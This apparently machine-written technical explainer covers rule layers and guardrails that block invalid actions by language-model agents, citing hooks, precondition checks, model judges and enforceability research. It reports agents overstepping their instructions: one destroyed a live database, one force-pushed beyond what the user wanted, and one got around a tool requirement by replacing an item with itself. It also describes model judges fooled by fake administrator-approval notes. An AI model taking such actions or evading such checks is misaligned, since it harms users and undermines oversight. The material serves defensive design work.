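# Rule-based guardrails that stop invalid actions by language-model agents: rules written by hand and rules inferred from failures

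## How a rule layer sits between an agent and its tools

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as the text of a web page, proposes an action, such as a click or a shell command, and receives the result. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into real clicks and commands. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. Because every action passes through the harness, the harness can also block actions. A rule layer is the part of the harness that checks each proposed action against explicit rules before the action runs, then allows it, blocks it or sends back a correction.

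Developers add rule layers because agents misuse tools that have real effects. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, describe an airline agent in τ²-Bench, a set of test tasks in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent can cancel a flight that the customer has already flown. The airline's policy forbids this, but the policy appears only in the agent's prompt, and the booking tool does not enforce it.

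### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of blue running shoes in size 42 from an online shop, and the agent has found the product page. The turn begins when the harness passes the model an observation, here the page's text, which includes a price, a colour menu set to blue, an empty size menu, and an "Add to cart" button. The model proposes clicking the button. Instead of performing the click immediately, the harness first runs the rule layer's check, which might require that the open page is a product page and that the selected options match the user's request. No size is selected, so the layer blocks the click and returns a message telling the model to choose size 42 first. The model receives this message as its next observation, selects the size, and proposes the same click again. The conditions now hold, so the harness performs the click. The next turn begins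 with the result, a cart containing one pair of shoes.

Each condition in that rule is a precondition, which must be true before the action may run. An action is invalid if any of its preconditions is false. The shop might reject an invalid action with an error ("please select a size"), in which case the agent loses little more than a turn. Or the shop might fill in a default and put size 40 in the cart. A silent default does more harm because no error appears and the agent may go on to pay.

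The rule layer can make two kinds of error. A miss lets an invalid action through. For example, a rule that only checks that the size menu is not empty would accept size 40 even when that size is wrong. A false block stops a valid action, such as buying a water bottle when the rule requires a size. Recovery means the agent completes the task correctly after a block.

A trace is the record of observations, actions and results in one run. Checking a rule often requires the trace, because many preconditions concern earlier steps. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) treats an agent's run as a log of events and lists rules over such logs, including one that the agent must authenticate a customer before it retrieves that customer's order. Developers also use traces to grade an agent after it has finished. In a sample refund task from Anthropic, the grader confirms that the agent called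 an identity check and refunded no more than 100. A rule layer could apply the same conditions before the refund goes out, but it would also have to require that the identity check come first.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users place rules between the model and its tools by attaching hooks, which are user-defined commands that the harness runs at fixed points. According to Anthropic's guide, a "PreToolUse" hook runs after the model has chosen a tool and before the tool starts. The harness passes the tool's name and arguments to the hook's script, including the full command line for a shell call. If the script exits with code 2, the harness blocks the call and sends the script's error text back to the model as the reason. Code 0 doesn't block the call, but the call must still pass the ordinary permission checks. If several hooks run on one call, the most restrictive result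 applies. In an example from Anthropic, a script denies any command that contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a whole directory without asking for confirmation, and the session continues. If the script itself crashes, the call usually goes ahead unless the user has set the hook to block on failure.

### Preconditions from planning, monitors from security

Preconditions have a long history in automated planning. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, designed a problem solver for a robot that moved around and rearranged objects. The program held its picture of the world as a set of logical statements, and it described everything the robot could do by a name, a precondition and effects. For `push(u, x, y)`, pushing object *u* from place *x* to place *y*, the precondition was

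AT(u, x) ∧ ATR(x),

meaning that the object is at *x* and so is the robot. The action was applicable only where the program could prove this formula from its statements. The effects came as a list of statements to delete, because the action made them false or doubtful, and a list of statements to add. The program assumed that everything else stayed as it was. When a useful action was not yet applicable, the program set itself the subproblem of reaching a state in which it was. "Choose size 42 first" does the same work in the shoe shop.

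STRIPS checked preconditions while it planned, before the robot moved. A companion program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried out the finished plan (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). A rule layer works at execution time and can do without the list of effects, because the shop computes what a click does and the layer only has to read the new page. But it does need a reliable statement of what is currently true, which STRIPS had from the start.

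The practice of placing a check between a program and its next step comes from computer security. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed mechanisms that watch a running program and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. One example policy forbids sending messages after reading a file, so that the program cannot leak what it has read. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, where any step may run. The first file read moves it to a "file read" state, where any step except a send may run. If the program then attempts a send, the monitor halts it before the message leaves. The monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far and the one about to happen, which limits the policies it can enforce.

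Halting a shopping agent at its first mistake would not be useful. Schneider considered notifying the program instead, so that it could try a different step, and found that letting monitors choose between notifying and halting does not change which policies they can enforce. *More Enforceable Security Policies* later analysed monitors that suppress or insert individual actions while the program keeps running. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this work to agents. Before an irreversible step such as a payment, Ray's gate takes the proposed action and the history of actions that have taken effect, then allows the proposed action, blocks it or substitutes another.

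Schneider required the monitor to catch every relevant step, and this condition applies fully to agents. A ban on sending works only if its author has identified every way to send, including those deep inside the system. In Claude Code, for example, a hook attached to the file-editing tools does not fire when the agent changes the same file through a shell command, and Anthropic advises users who must see every change to cover the shell as well.

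### Code, model judges and training

The check itself can be ordinary code or another model. Hong and colleagues call checks written in code symbolic guardrails. Before `cancel_ticket(user, ticket)` runs, for example, the code verifies that the user owns the ticket. The original tool took only a ticket number, so the researchers had to add a user field for the check to compare. The same inputs always give the same result, so a developer can read the check, test it and reason about what it rules out. Dedicated rule languages such as AgentSpec serve the same purpose. But a badly chosen condition gives the same wrong result every time. When Anthropic compares methods of grading agents, it describes code as fast and reproducible but faults it for rejecting valid variations that its author did not expect.

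A model acting as judge reads the proposed action and decides whether it is acceptable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a widely used one. Fixed rules first allow read-only tools and edits inside the project directory. Everything else goes to a classifier, a Claude model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. The classifier first makes a quick pass that leans towards blocking, then reviews anything flagged in a slower pass with written reasoning.

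This pipeline blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though that figure is rough because there were so few cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's history. Later in 2026, auto mode became the standard setting on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

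Code would not settle the pull-request case easily either. No field in the tool call records how much the user meant by "clean up", and a rule that blocked every force-push would also block the ones users ask for. Code can decide only from the facts available to it. In an assistant that handles email and payments, code can enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient by adding them up, but a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved addresses needs a person or a model to decide whether a text contains personal data. A rule layer can combine the two by having code apply a condition to a fact supplied by a model. Barke and Murali point to this mixture in a cooking agent whose rules refer to "rotten" food. The logic of such a rule is exact, but the rule can still give the wrong result if the model misjudges the food.

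Training changes which actions an agent proposes, and better models break fewer rules. In the τ²-Bench airline tasks, Hong and colleagues recorded violations in 52% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o and in 20% with the later GPT-5. Both models had the full policy in their prompts, so written instructions did not prevent all violations. With coded checks in place, neither model had any recorded violations. The experiment's design guaranteed this result, because it counted only violations that the checks can detect, and the checks block all of those. The result still shows how a rule layer differs from training and prompting, which make invalid proposals less likely but do not control what happens after the agent makes one.

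### Where a rule's evidence comes from, and who writes it

A rule may be based on a specification, such as a company policy, a manual or a tool's interface, or on observed failures. Its author may be a person, a model or a search program. Any of these authors may use either kind of evidence, since people often learn from failures and models can work from a specification.

In *My AI Adoption Journey*, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto (2026) uses the term "harness engineering" for answering each mistake by an agent with a change that prevents a repeat. Every line in the agent instructions for the Ghostty project was written by hand in response to some bad behaviour. Those lines are advice to the model and block nothing, but the same sort of evidence can support an enforced rule. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when the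 agent destroyed the live system, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to mix up real resources with ones that were safe to delete. After such a failure, an engineer could write a hook by hand that refuses to delete anything on a list of production resources until a person confirms.

MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical-record tasks, had no safety policy of its own, so Hong and colleagues had models draft requirements from a specification. Given a description of the assistant's purpose and tools, GPT-5.2 drafted 50 requirements without seeing any failed runs. An automated hazard analysis with GPT-5 added 38 more, and one of the researchers then coded the checks. The researchers set aside 31 of the 88 requirements as out of scope, in some cases because the model had made up requirements that the tools could not support.

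Other systems have a model write the code as well. Hong and colleagues class one of these, GuardAgent, with the model judges because a language model writes its guard code. That seems right if the model writes new code for each decision. If it writes the code once and the harness keeps it, the check is as repeatable as any other, though the rule itself may still be a bad one, as a rule written by a person may be.

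The usual labels are independent of both distinctions. A hand-written rule is one a person writes from a specification, policy or tool interface. An inferred rule is one a model or program produces from data, such as rejected actions or failed traces. A failure-derived rule is any rule based on an observed failure, whoever writes it. The hook against deleting production resources would be one.

Both the author of a set of rules and the evidence the author used can affect how well the rules work. Suppose rules that a model extracts from failed runs catch more invalid actions than rules an engineer wrote from the manual. The failures may have exposed mistakes that nobody foresaw when writing the manual. Or the model may have written more rules, and would have done as well using the manual. To separate these explanations, a test has to hold either the evidence or the author fixed, for example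 by giving the engineer and the model the same failed runs.

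## Which invalid actions a rule can detect

A rule can detect an invalid action only if it can read the facts that make the action invalid. Those facts may be in a tool's description, the current page, the trace, a company policy or the user's request. The table groups invalid actions by what a rule has to read, with examples from the agent that buys running shoes.

| Kind of invalid action | Example | What the rule has to read |
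|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The agent calls `add_to_basket`, but the tool's name is `add_to_cart` | The list of tools and their arguments |
| Impossible in the current state | The agent orders a pair that has sold out | The current page state |
| Step out of order | The agent pays before entering a delivery address | The trace |
| Breach of policy | The agent spends more than the account's daily limit | The policy and every fact it refers to |
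| Outside the task | The agent adds socks that nobody asked for | The user's request |
| Before the evidence exists | The agent buys "the cheapest pair" after opening one listing | The trace and a list of what the agent should have examined |

### Malformed and impossible calls

Malformed calls are the easiest invalid actions to detect. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) describes a checker that rejects a call if the tool does not exist, if an argument is missing or undeclared, or if a value has the wrong type, such as "lots" for a numeric amount. The checker needs no knowledge of the task. Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke such errors and recorded 322 bad calls. The checker rejected all of them, but this result was guaranteed because Iyer used the same tool list to label the errors and to catch them. Many interfaces already prevent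 some of these errors. Models invented a tool 34 times when they wrote calls as free text, but only 3 times when the interface restricted them to the declared tools.

A call can also be well formed but make no sense. *AgentRx* (2026) records a shopping agent that tried to cancel some items with a tool for modifying orders. The tool requires a replacement item, and the agent gave none. A few steps later, the agent tried to get around the requirement by replacing an item with itself. A check for missing arguments would stop the first attempt but not the second, which would take a rule that compares the old item with the new one to detect.

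Other calls fail because of the current state. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, built a harness that keeps a table of verified facts. A tool may run only if the table satisfies its precondition, and the tool's result enters the table only if it passes a further check, the postcondition. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects agents to real services such as maps and code repositories, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all tool calls:

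| Reason for rejection | Share of all tool calls |
|---|---|
| Invented value, such as a file ID that does not exist | 8.4% |
| Wrong format | 5.1% |
| Missing dependency, such as a permission the agent never obtained | 4.1% |
| **Rejected before running** | **17.6%** |
| Empty result | 6.3% |
| Result that does not fit the request or the recorded state | 5.5% |
| **Rejected after running** | **11.8%** |

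The paper's appendix describes the 17.6% as a share of rejections, but the two subtotals add up to the overall rejection rate only if they are shares of all calls. On that reading, invented values make up 29% of rejections and missing dependencies 14%.

An invented file ID usually has the right type, so a rule needs a list of real IDs to detect it. The figures also count ToolGate's rejections whether or not they were correct. In one example, a user asks about the weather in New York and the first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny. ToolGate rejects this answer because the tool's postcondition also requires a humidity reading, which the user didn't ask for.

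Checks on results (postconditions) contributed more than checks on proposed actions (preconditions). With GPT-5.2, average success on three groups of MCP-Universe tasks fell from 57.0% to 52.5% when the researchers removed the preconditions, and to 46.2% when they removed the postconditions. Many errors evidently show up only after a tool has run, which is too late to prevent a permanent effect.

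### Steps out of order

In *CostBench* (2025), a benchmark of planning with tools, agents often call a tool before they have the input it requires. One agent searched for candidate locations and then skipped to the second refinement step, which uses the output of the first. Such calls were the most common type of failed call across models, even though the prompt stated the correct sequence. A rule can detect them by checking whether the earlier step appears in the trace.

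*OntoGuard* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls constraints of this kind behavioural and distinguishes them from environmental constraints, which concern what the world physically allows. Its example is a genetics task from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The agent grows plants and uses bees to pollinate them. If the plants are fully grown but have not flowered, trying to pick up a seed violates an environmental constraint because there are no seeds. Opening the beehive is physically possible, but it violates a behavioural constraint because the bees have nothing to pollinate yet.

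OntoGuard derives both sets of constraints mainly from recorded expert runs. For the behavioural set, a program counts which actions occur in the five steps before a given action and turns the frequent ones into prerequisites. For the environmental set, it compares the state before and after each action, and a language model fills the gaps from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. An action runs only if the trace contains all its prerequisites and the current state allows it. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation and tries again. Because the behavioural check covers past actions but not their outcomes, it can only approximate some conditions. For example, a rule that requires a "wait" before the beehive opens would also accept a wait that was too short for the plants to flower.

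With GPT-4 as the agent's model, OntoGuard scored 89.56 out of 100 across ScienceWorld's 30 task types, compared with 85.91 for DGAP, the best earlier method. These scores are the best of three runs, so they overstate typical performance. For four tasks, the researchers averaged the runs instead. Agents succeeded in 86% of attempts at these tasks with OntoGuard, 83% with DGAP and 57% with ReAct, a standard agent loop without such checks.

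Liu, Ren and colleagues also tested the checker separately, on 200 valid actions from expert runs and 200 invalid ones from ReAct's failures. The rates they report imply that it blocked 31 of the valid actions and let through two or three of the invalid ones. GPT-4, judging the same actions without rules, blocked only 12 valid actions but let through about 58 invalid ones. All the invalid actions had raised errors or broken physical constraints, so the test hardly covers actions taken too early, such as opening the beehive.

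The false blocks occur because a valid shortcut can look like a skipped step, such as going straight from A to C when the experts always went from A to B to C. Removing the behavioural constraints raised the score from 91.6 to 98.5 in a task about finding the longest-lived animal, but usually lowered scores in longer tasks.

### An edit that breaks no policy but comes too early

Suppose a coding agent is about to fix a bug by changing a function. It has read the function but none of the code that calls it. No policy forbids the edit and no required step is out of order, but a caller may depend on the behaviour that the edit removes. The edit might be correct, but the agent doesn't yet have good grounds for making it.

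*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, a rule layer designed for this case. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and an outline of the code, then lists what the agent should examine before it edits or submits anything. An item on this list can be abstract at first, such as "inspect the callers of the function to be edited". When the agent proposes to edit a particular function, ECLoop looks up its callers and searches the trace for evidence that the agent has viewed them. If the trace doesn't show that the agent has viewed them all, ECLoop holds the edit and tells the agent which callers remain. It always allows the agent to read, search and run diagnostics.

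In ECLoop, a model writes the conditions, but ordinary code checks whether the trace satisfies them, so the agent cannot pass just by claiming to have investigated. It can still pass if it opens the right file but misunderstands it. ECLoop holds back the same edit or submission at most three times, then lets it through and records the unmet conditions.

On the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ECLoop raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 56.2% to 68.0% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 75.8% to 80.6% in a simple agent harness. The gains were similar in OpenAI's Codex CLI. In the simple harness, GPT-5-mini with ECLoop solved 68 tasks that it had failed without ECLoop and failed 9 that it had solved without it. Both the advice and the blocking contributed. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system and 58 when ECLoop listed the missing evidence without blocking any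 actions.

If a bug report is vague, the model can list irrelevant conditions or omit important ones. The same model also runs the agent, so it may overlook the same things in both roles.

### Which policies a gate can enforce

The policies in Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* apply to an assistant that sends emails and transfers money:

- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
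- Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a cap *c* in a day.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

Ray asks which policies a gate could enforce perfectly, and starts from four premises:

1. The gate decides before an action takes effect and cannot undo the effect afterwards.
2. It decides from the actions that have taken effect so far, the proposed action, and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts supplied from outside, such as "this email contains personal data".
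3. It must be sound, meaning that it never lets through an action that breaks the policy, whatever the agent proposes.
4. It must be transparent, meaning that it never interferes with an agent whose proposals all comply.

The main result is that a gate can meet these demands only for policies that satisfy two conditions. Every violation must happen at a definite point, after which no later action can correct it. The gate must also have enough information to determine whether a proposed action would reach that point. When both conditions hold, the gate can enforce the policy simply by following the run and refusing any action that would cause a violation.

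The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" shows why the definite point matters. A transparent gate has to allow the payment, because an agent that pays and then confirms complies. If another agent makes the same payment and never confirms it, the gate has no moment at which it can detect a violation, since the agent could always confirm later, and it cannot reverse the payment. A system that held the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the policy, but only where the payment can be delayed.

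The cap and the revocation rule both pass Ray's test. For the cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient *k* and day *w*, and blocks a transfer of amount *v* if

spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* > *c*.

A daily transfer limit needs a reliable clock to assign each transfer to a day. To enforce revocation, the gate only needs to set a marker when the user withdraws access. A violation of the email policy also happens at a definite moment, when the email is sent, and code can check whether the recipient is on the approved list. But the gate relies on a fallible judge to recognise personal data, so Ray's result guarantees only that the gate acts correctly on the judge's answers.

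A fallible judge that is tuned to miss fewer attacks generally blocks more harmless instructions. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 97 harmless instructions and 35 attackers' instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack agents. When Ray set the threshold to keep misses below 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. A deployed judge could do better, because the small number of attacks forced a cautious threshold and the judges saw only the instructions, not the rest of the run. Judges can also be manipulated by text that would not change a rule's running total of transfers. Adding a short note that claimed an administrator's approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models.

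Judging whether an action lies outside the task requires knowing who asked for it. In another of Ray's tests, models rated 123 tool calls twice, with identical wording each time. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which has no authority to give orders. A checker that reads only the call can do no better than chance on this test. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier 97% of the time, counting ties as half, while one with 3 billion did so 56% of the time. Code is enough when a task explicitly lists forbidden tools, as some tasks do in *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents that call tools.

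### Legal but bad moves

An agent can choose a poor hotel or an overpriced pair of shoes without violating any precondition, just as a losing move in chess can be legal. By the definitions used here, such an action is valid, so a rule layer that lets it through has made no error, though the task may still fail.

Some bad choices violate a precondition that the rule layer lacks the information to check. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a 2026 study of errors in tool calls, replaced correct arguments with wrong ones that had the right form: Manchester for London, another patient's identifier, a date shifted by 180 days. Each would pass a format check, and the identifier would also pass a check that the patient exists. Iyer shows that this limit is general. If the arguments meant for one tool also fit another, no check against the tool list can distinguish a call to the wrong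 tool from a proper one.

More information helps in some of these cases. For example, if the user's request names London, a rule can check that the call uses the same city, but it has nothing to check against if the user asks for "somewhere pleasant for a weekend". Evaluators can often recognise a wrong value because they know the correct final state. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* uses this method to identify runs with the right tools in the right order but the wrong values. A rule layer doesn't have the correct final state while the agent is working, so it would have to solve the task itself to reject every bad choice.

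### Valid-looking actions based on false beliefs

A well-formed call can also be invalid because the agent is mistaken about its environment, as Claude Code was when it destroyed the live course database. A hook with a list of production resources would catch that mistake only if the agent could not change the list. A rule that relies on the agent's own description of the situation would check the call against the same false information.

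An action sometimes shows what the agent believes. If an edit command quotes the text to be replaced, a rule can check whether that text is in the file. If it isn't, the agent was wrong about the file's contents. A rule can't make this check when the edit gives only a line number. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a study of shell commands and code edits, similarly concludes that an action is safe to check when it can be compared with the content it affects. Some of the study's lightweight checks were exact and raised no false alarms. All the errors came from a looser group of checks with incomplete coverage.

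Rules that require evidence catch false beliefs that an agent holds because it didn't check. *ACCORD* (2026) attributes 8 of 30 failures on simulated household tasks and 11 of 30 on tasks with everyday apps to agents that acted before they had the information they needed. One agent, asked to delete a payment card everywhere, deleted it from one app and assumed that no other app stored it. A rule could require the agent to query every app before it reports success. *ACCORD* also describes failures in which the agent had the information but didn't use it, and a rule that only checks whether the agent looked would miss those.

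### Steps the agent never proposes

Rules that check proposed actions run only when the agent proposes one. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), for instance, examine each tool call before it runs, so they can't detect that an agent has skipped a required step if it then stops without making another call. *FAMA* (2026), which catalogues failures by agents that use tools, includes a failure of this kind, in which the agent gets the user's confirmation to proceed but never carries out the action.

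A rule can detect some omissions later in the run. In *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark of compliance with written manuals, missing calls accounted for 76% of failures, while calls in the wrong order were rare. Agents tended to make a change without first running the lookups that the manual required. A rule that makes those lookups a precondition of the change can detect this, but it can't detect a missing step that no later action depends on.

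Security flaws in code are often of this second sort. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a "Remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. Every edit the agent made was acceptable and the feature passed its tests, but the agent never wrote the server check that rejects expired sessions, so an old login cookie kept working.

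On SusVibes, a benchmark for the security of code written by agents, 57% of the GLM-5.3 runs that produced working code left out a required safety step, and 30% contained a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%. A run could count towards both figures, and another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, assigned the labels, so the exact rates depend on its judgement. Even a perfect filter for forbidden actions would have left the code from many of these runs insecure.

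A harness can make some omissions detectable by treating "finish" as an action with its own preconditions. The payment policy then becomes "the agent may not finish while a payment is unconfirmed". This version passes Ray's test because it is violated at a definite point. ECLoop, by Xu and colleagues, works the same way, checking the evidence conditions again when the agent tries to submit its patch.

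A check at the end of a run can reject the result and report what is missing, but it cannot make the agent do the missing work. It never runs if the agent crashes or uses up its allotted steps, and it may run too late to prevent harm, such as a password left exposed during the run.

Detecting a missing step also requires knowing which steps were required. If a known requirement is to delete an unencrypted copy of customer records, code can check whether the file still exists. Working out the required steps from the task is much harder. Feng and colleagues gave 14 models complete runs and asked which required safety steps were missing. The best model found 49% of them. ObligationGuard, a model the researchers trained for this purpose, found 58%. In 22% of runs, it identified exactly the missing steps or correctly reported that none were missing. An 8-billion-parameter version of ObligationGuard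 raised the share of tasks that an agent completed securely from 6.5% to 15.1%.

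## The parts of a rule

A rule that checks an agent's actions has five parts. The trigger is the event that makes the harness evaluate the rule, such as a proposed click. The scope limits where the rule applies, for example to one website or folder. The condition tests the current state and the trace. The intervention is what the harness does when the test fails. The release condition determines when the harness stops intervening, usually once the preconditions hold or a person has approved the action.

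A rule misses every action that its trigger leaves out. Claude Code has separate tools for two command shells, Bash and PowerShell. On Windows machines without Git Bash, it offers only PowerShell, so a hook attached to the Bash tool alone never runs on those machines, as Anthropic warns in its reference manual.

A rule with too wide a scope blocks valid actions. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns a project's written instructions for coding agents into executable checks. In one project, the instruction "Use pytest", which names a Python testing tool, appears under the headings "Backend" and "Testing", so it applies only to backend tests. ContextCov attaches the headings to the instruction before a model writes the check, because otherwise the check might require pytest across the whole project. Where the wording leaves the scope open, ContextCov applies the strict reading. For example, it turns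 "Use pnpm" into a check that blocks three other package managers everywhere, and developers who meant something narrower have to reword the instruction or mark an exception.

### AgentSpec's definition

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a small language for writing rules. One of their examples guards bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
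enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If the agent proposes a transfer to someone outside the family, the harness pauses and asks the user to confirm it.

Formally, a rule *r* has three components:

r = (ηᵣ, Pᵣ, Eᵣ)

- ηᵣ is the triggering event. It can be a change of state, a proposed action or the end of the task. Developers can add events for their own field, such as a self-driving car detecting rain.
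- Pᵣ is a set of predicates, which are functions that return true or false. Each predicate pᵣ takes the user's request *u* and the trajectory τᵢ.
- Eᵣ is a sequence of enforcement functions, which carry out the intervention.

The trajectory is the formal counterpart of a trace:

τᵢ = s₀ –a₀→ s₁ –a₁→ … –aᵢ₋₁→ sᵢ

Here s₀ is the starting state, a₀ is the first action, and sᵢ is the current state at step *i*. The agent has proposed the next action, aᵢ, but the harness has not run it yet. A violation occurs if the event ηᵣ happens and pᵣ(u, τᵢ) is true for every predicate in Pᵣ. Each enforcement function eᵣ then turns the trajectory τᵢ into a new one, eᵣ(τᵢ). AgentSpec has four such functions:

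| Function | Effect |
|---|---|
| `stop` | Replaces the proposed action with a_f, the action that ends the task |
| `user_inspection` | Leaves the trajectory alone if the user agrees, and otherwise ends the task with a_f |
| `invoke_action` | Runs an action a_p that the rule's author chose in advance |
| `llm_self_examine` | Gives the model an observation ωᵣ, which reports the violation, and has it plan a corrective action a_c |

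The harness applies every function of every violated rule. If the last action now ends the task, the agent stops. Otherwise the harness performs the action and the loop continues.

AgentSpec's predicates describe the violation, so a precondition appears in negated form, as in the transfer rule. If a refund requires A, B and C, it is invalid if any of them is false. But a rule fires only when all its predicates are true, so one that lists `!A`, `!B` and `!C` fires only when all three preconditions are false. To catch every invalid refund, the rule's author must write three separate rules or one predicate that combines the tests.

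The language has no field for scope or release. A rule writer can express the scope through the trigger or the predicates, and the rule stops firing once a predicate becomes false. Evaluating the predicates adds little delay, which Wang and colleagues measured at an average of 2.8 milliseconds on a coding agent whose runs took about 25 seconds.

### A refund rule on four proposals

A customer-service agent works in a shop's order system. A customer writes that the shoes in order 1182 arrived torn and asks for the money back. Each order has its own page with a "Refund" button, so a click on the wrong page would pay the wrong customer. In pseudocode, a rule for this button could look like this:

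```
rule refund
trigger:      before click("Refund")
scope:        the shop's order system
require:      task.type = "refund"
              page.type = "order" and page.order = task.order
              trace has no completed refund of task.order
if unmet:     block, and return a message about the first unmet condition
release:      all conditions hold, or a person approves the click
retry limit:  after 3 blocks by this rule, ask a person
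```

The `task` values come from the customer's request and the `page` values from the current screen. The example takes both as known. In each of the four cases below, the agent proposes the same click, and the trace contains no earlier refund.

| Proposal | Task type | Open page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Refund | Order 1182 | Allow |
| Wrong page | Refund | Order 1128 | Block: "Order 1128 is open. Open order 1182 first." |
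| Wrong task type | Exchange | Order 1182 | Block: "The customer asked for an exchange." |
| Repeated after a block | Refund | Still order 1128 | Block again with the same message |

In the wrong-page case, the agent has confused two similar order numbers. A looser rule that accepted any order page would have allowed this click.

In the wrong-task case, the customer wants a larger size instead of a refund. The right order is open and the shop would accept the refund, so only the task type reveals the error. If the harness had misread the customer's message as a refund request, the rule would have missed the error.

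After the wrong-page case, the agent repeats the click without changing the page, so the rule blocks it again. If the agent had opened order 1182 first, the rule would have allowed the click. A third block would bring in a person, who could approve the refund or take over the case. Once a refund has gone through, the condition on the trace blocks another click that might pay the customer twice.

### Kinds of intervention

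Blocking is the surest way to prevent an action, but it also stops valid actions whenever the condition is wrong. AgentSpec's `stop` goes further and ends the whole task. One AgentSpec rule for a household robot stops the agent from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet. With a full set of hand-written rules, the agent completed none of the hazardous tasks in the test, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

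When a rule is too broad, asking the user does less damage than blocking the action. Wang and colleagues tested a coding agent on risky instructions, with rules that called for human inspection. By their per-category counts, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the inspectors let 58 run because they were harmless. A block would have stopped all 58. But asking works only if someone is available to answer. For unattended runs, Claude Code has a "defer" decision, which ends the turn and saves the pending call until another program has collected an answer.

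The harness can also substitute another action. In the refund example, it could open order 1182 itself instead of telling the agent to do so. This saves a turn, but the rule's author has to know the right action in advance. Substitution can also interfere with other checks. A Claude Code hook can rewrite a tool's arguments, but in auto mode Claude Code may then deny the rewritten call, because the earlier safety review covered only the version the model wrote.

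Feedback tells the agent what was wrong. It works well with a block, as in the refund rule. When an agent working on Microsoft's VS Code editor tries a forbidden build command, ContextCov blocks it, quotes the rule and points the agent to the build output it should read instead. Feedback can also come without a block. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system for single agents and teams of agents, calls this "reflection". The action goes ahead, and the agent receives a comment that may help it correct course. Reflection suits uncertain conditions and actions the agent can undo.

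The weakest intervention only adds an instruction to the model's context. A Claude Code hook can do this with the `additionalContext` field. Anthropic advises writing this text as a statement of fact, such as "The deployment target is production", because text that looks like a system command can trigger the model's defences against planted instructions. Claude then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as context.

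### Why an instruction is only advice

Unlike an added instruction or a policy in the prompt, a block can stop a forbidden action after the model has proposed it, even if the model overlooked or misread the rule.

The same sentence can serve either purpose, and developers may not notice which one they have. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's instructions for Claude Code. Yan used a model to pick out 870 security rules and look for a built-in control that could enforce each one, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a match, depending on how closely the control had to fit. For example, a permission rule can block the exact command in "Do not run rails credentials", but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because none can read what a commit contains. Yan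 didn't count hooks as built-in controls, so some of the remaining rules could still be enforced with extra code.

Sharma measured the effect of adding enforcement to written instructions. An agent running GPT-5.2 attempted 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, always with the project's instructions in its context. With the instructions alone, 67.0% of the final patches had no violations. When ContextCov also ran its checks and returned the errors to the agent, this rose to 88.3%, and the share of bugs fixed rose from 53.0% to 57.3%. Comments from a second model that reviewed the patches lowered compliance to 50.3%.

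ContextCov's advantage in compliance is partly due to using the same checks to give feedback and measure the result. When people reviewed a sample of violations that these checks had found in existing code, they judged 17% to be false alarms. The gain in bugs fixed is stronger evidence because separate tests measured it.

### A rules file and a gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare a written rules file with an enforced gate. Dhuri tested four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Dhuri built 20 small web applications and wrote a three-step programming task for each, graded by hidden tests. Claude Code worked on all 20 and the others on about 12 each. Every agent worked under three conditions: with no file, with a 278-word rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri switched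 off the agents' own permission prompts.

Three of the agents also faced four boundaries in separate tasks:

- A service refused the approved request, while an older route marked "do not use" would have worked.
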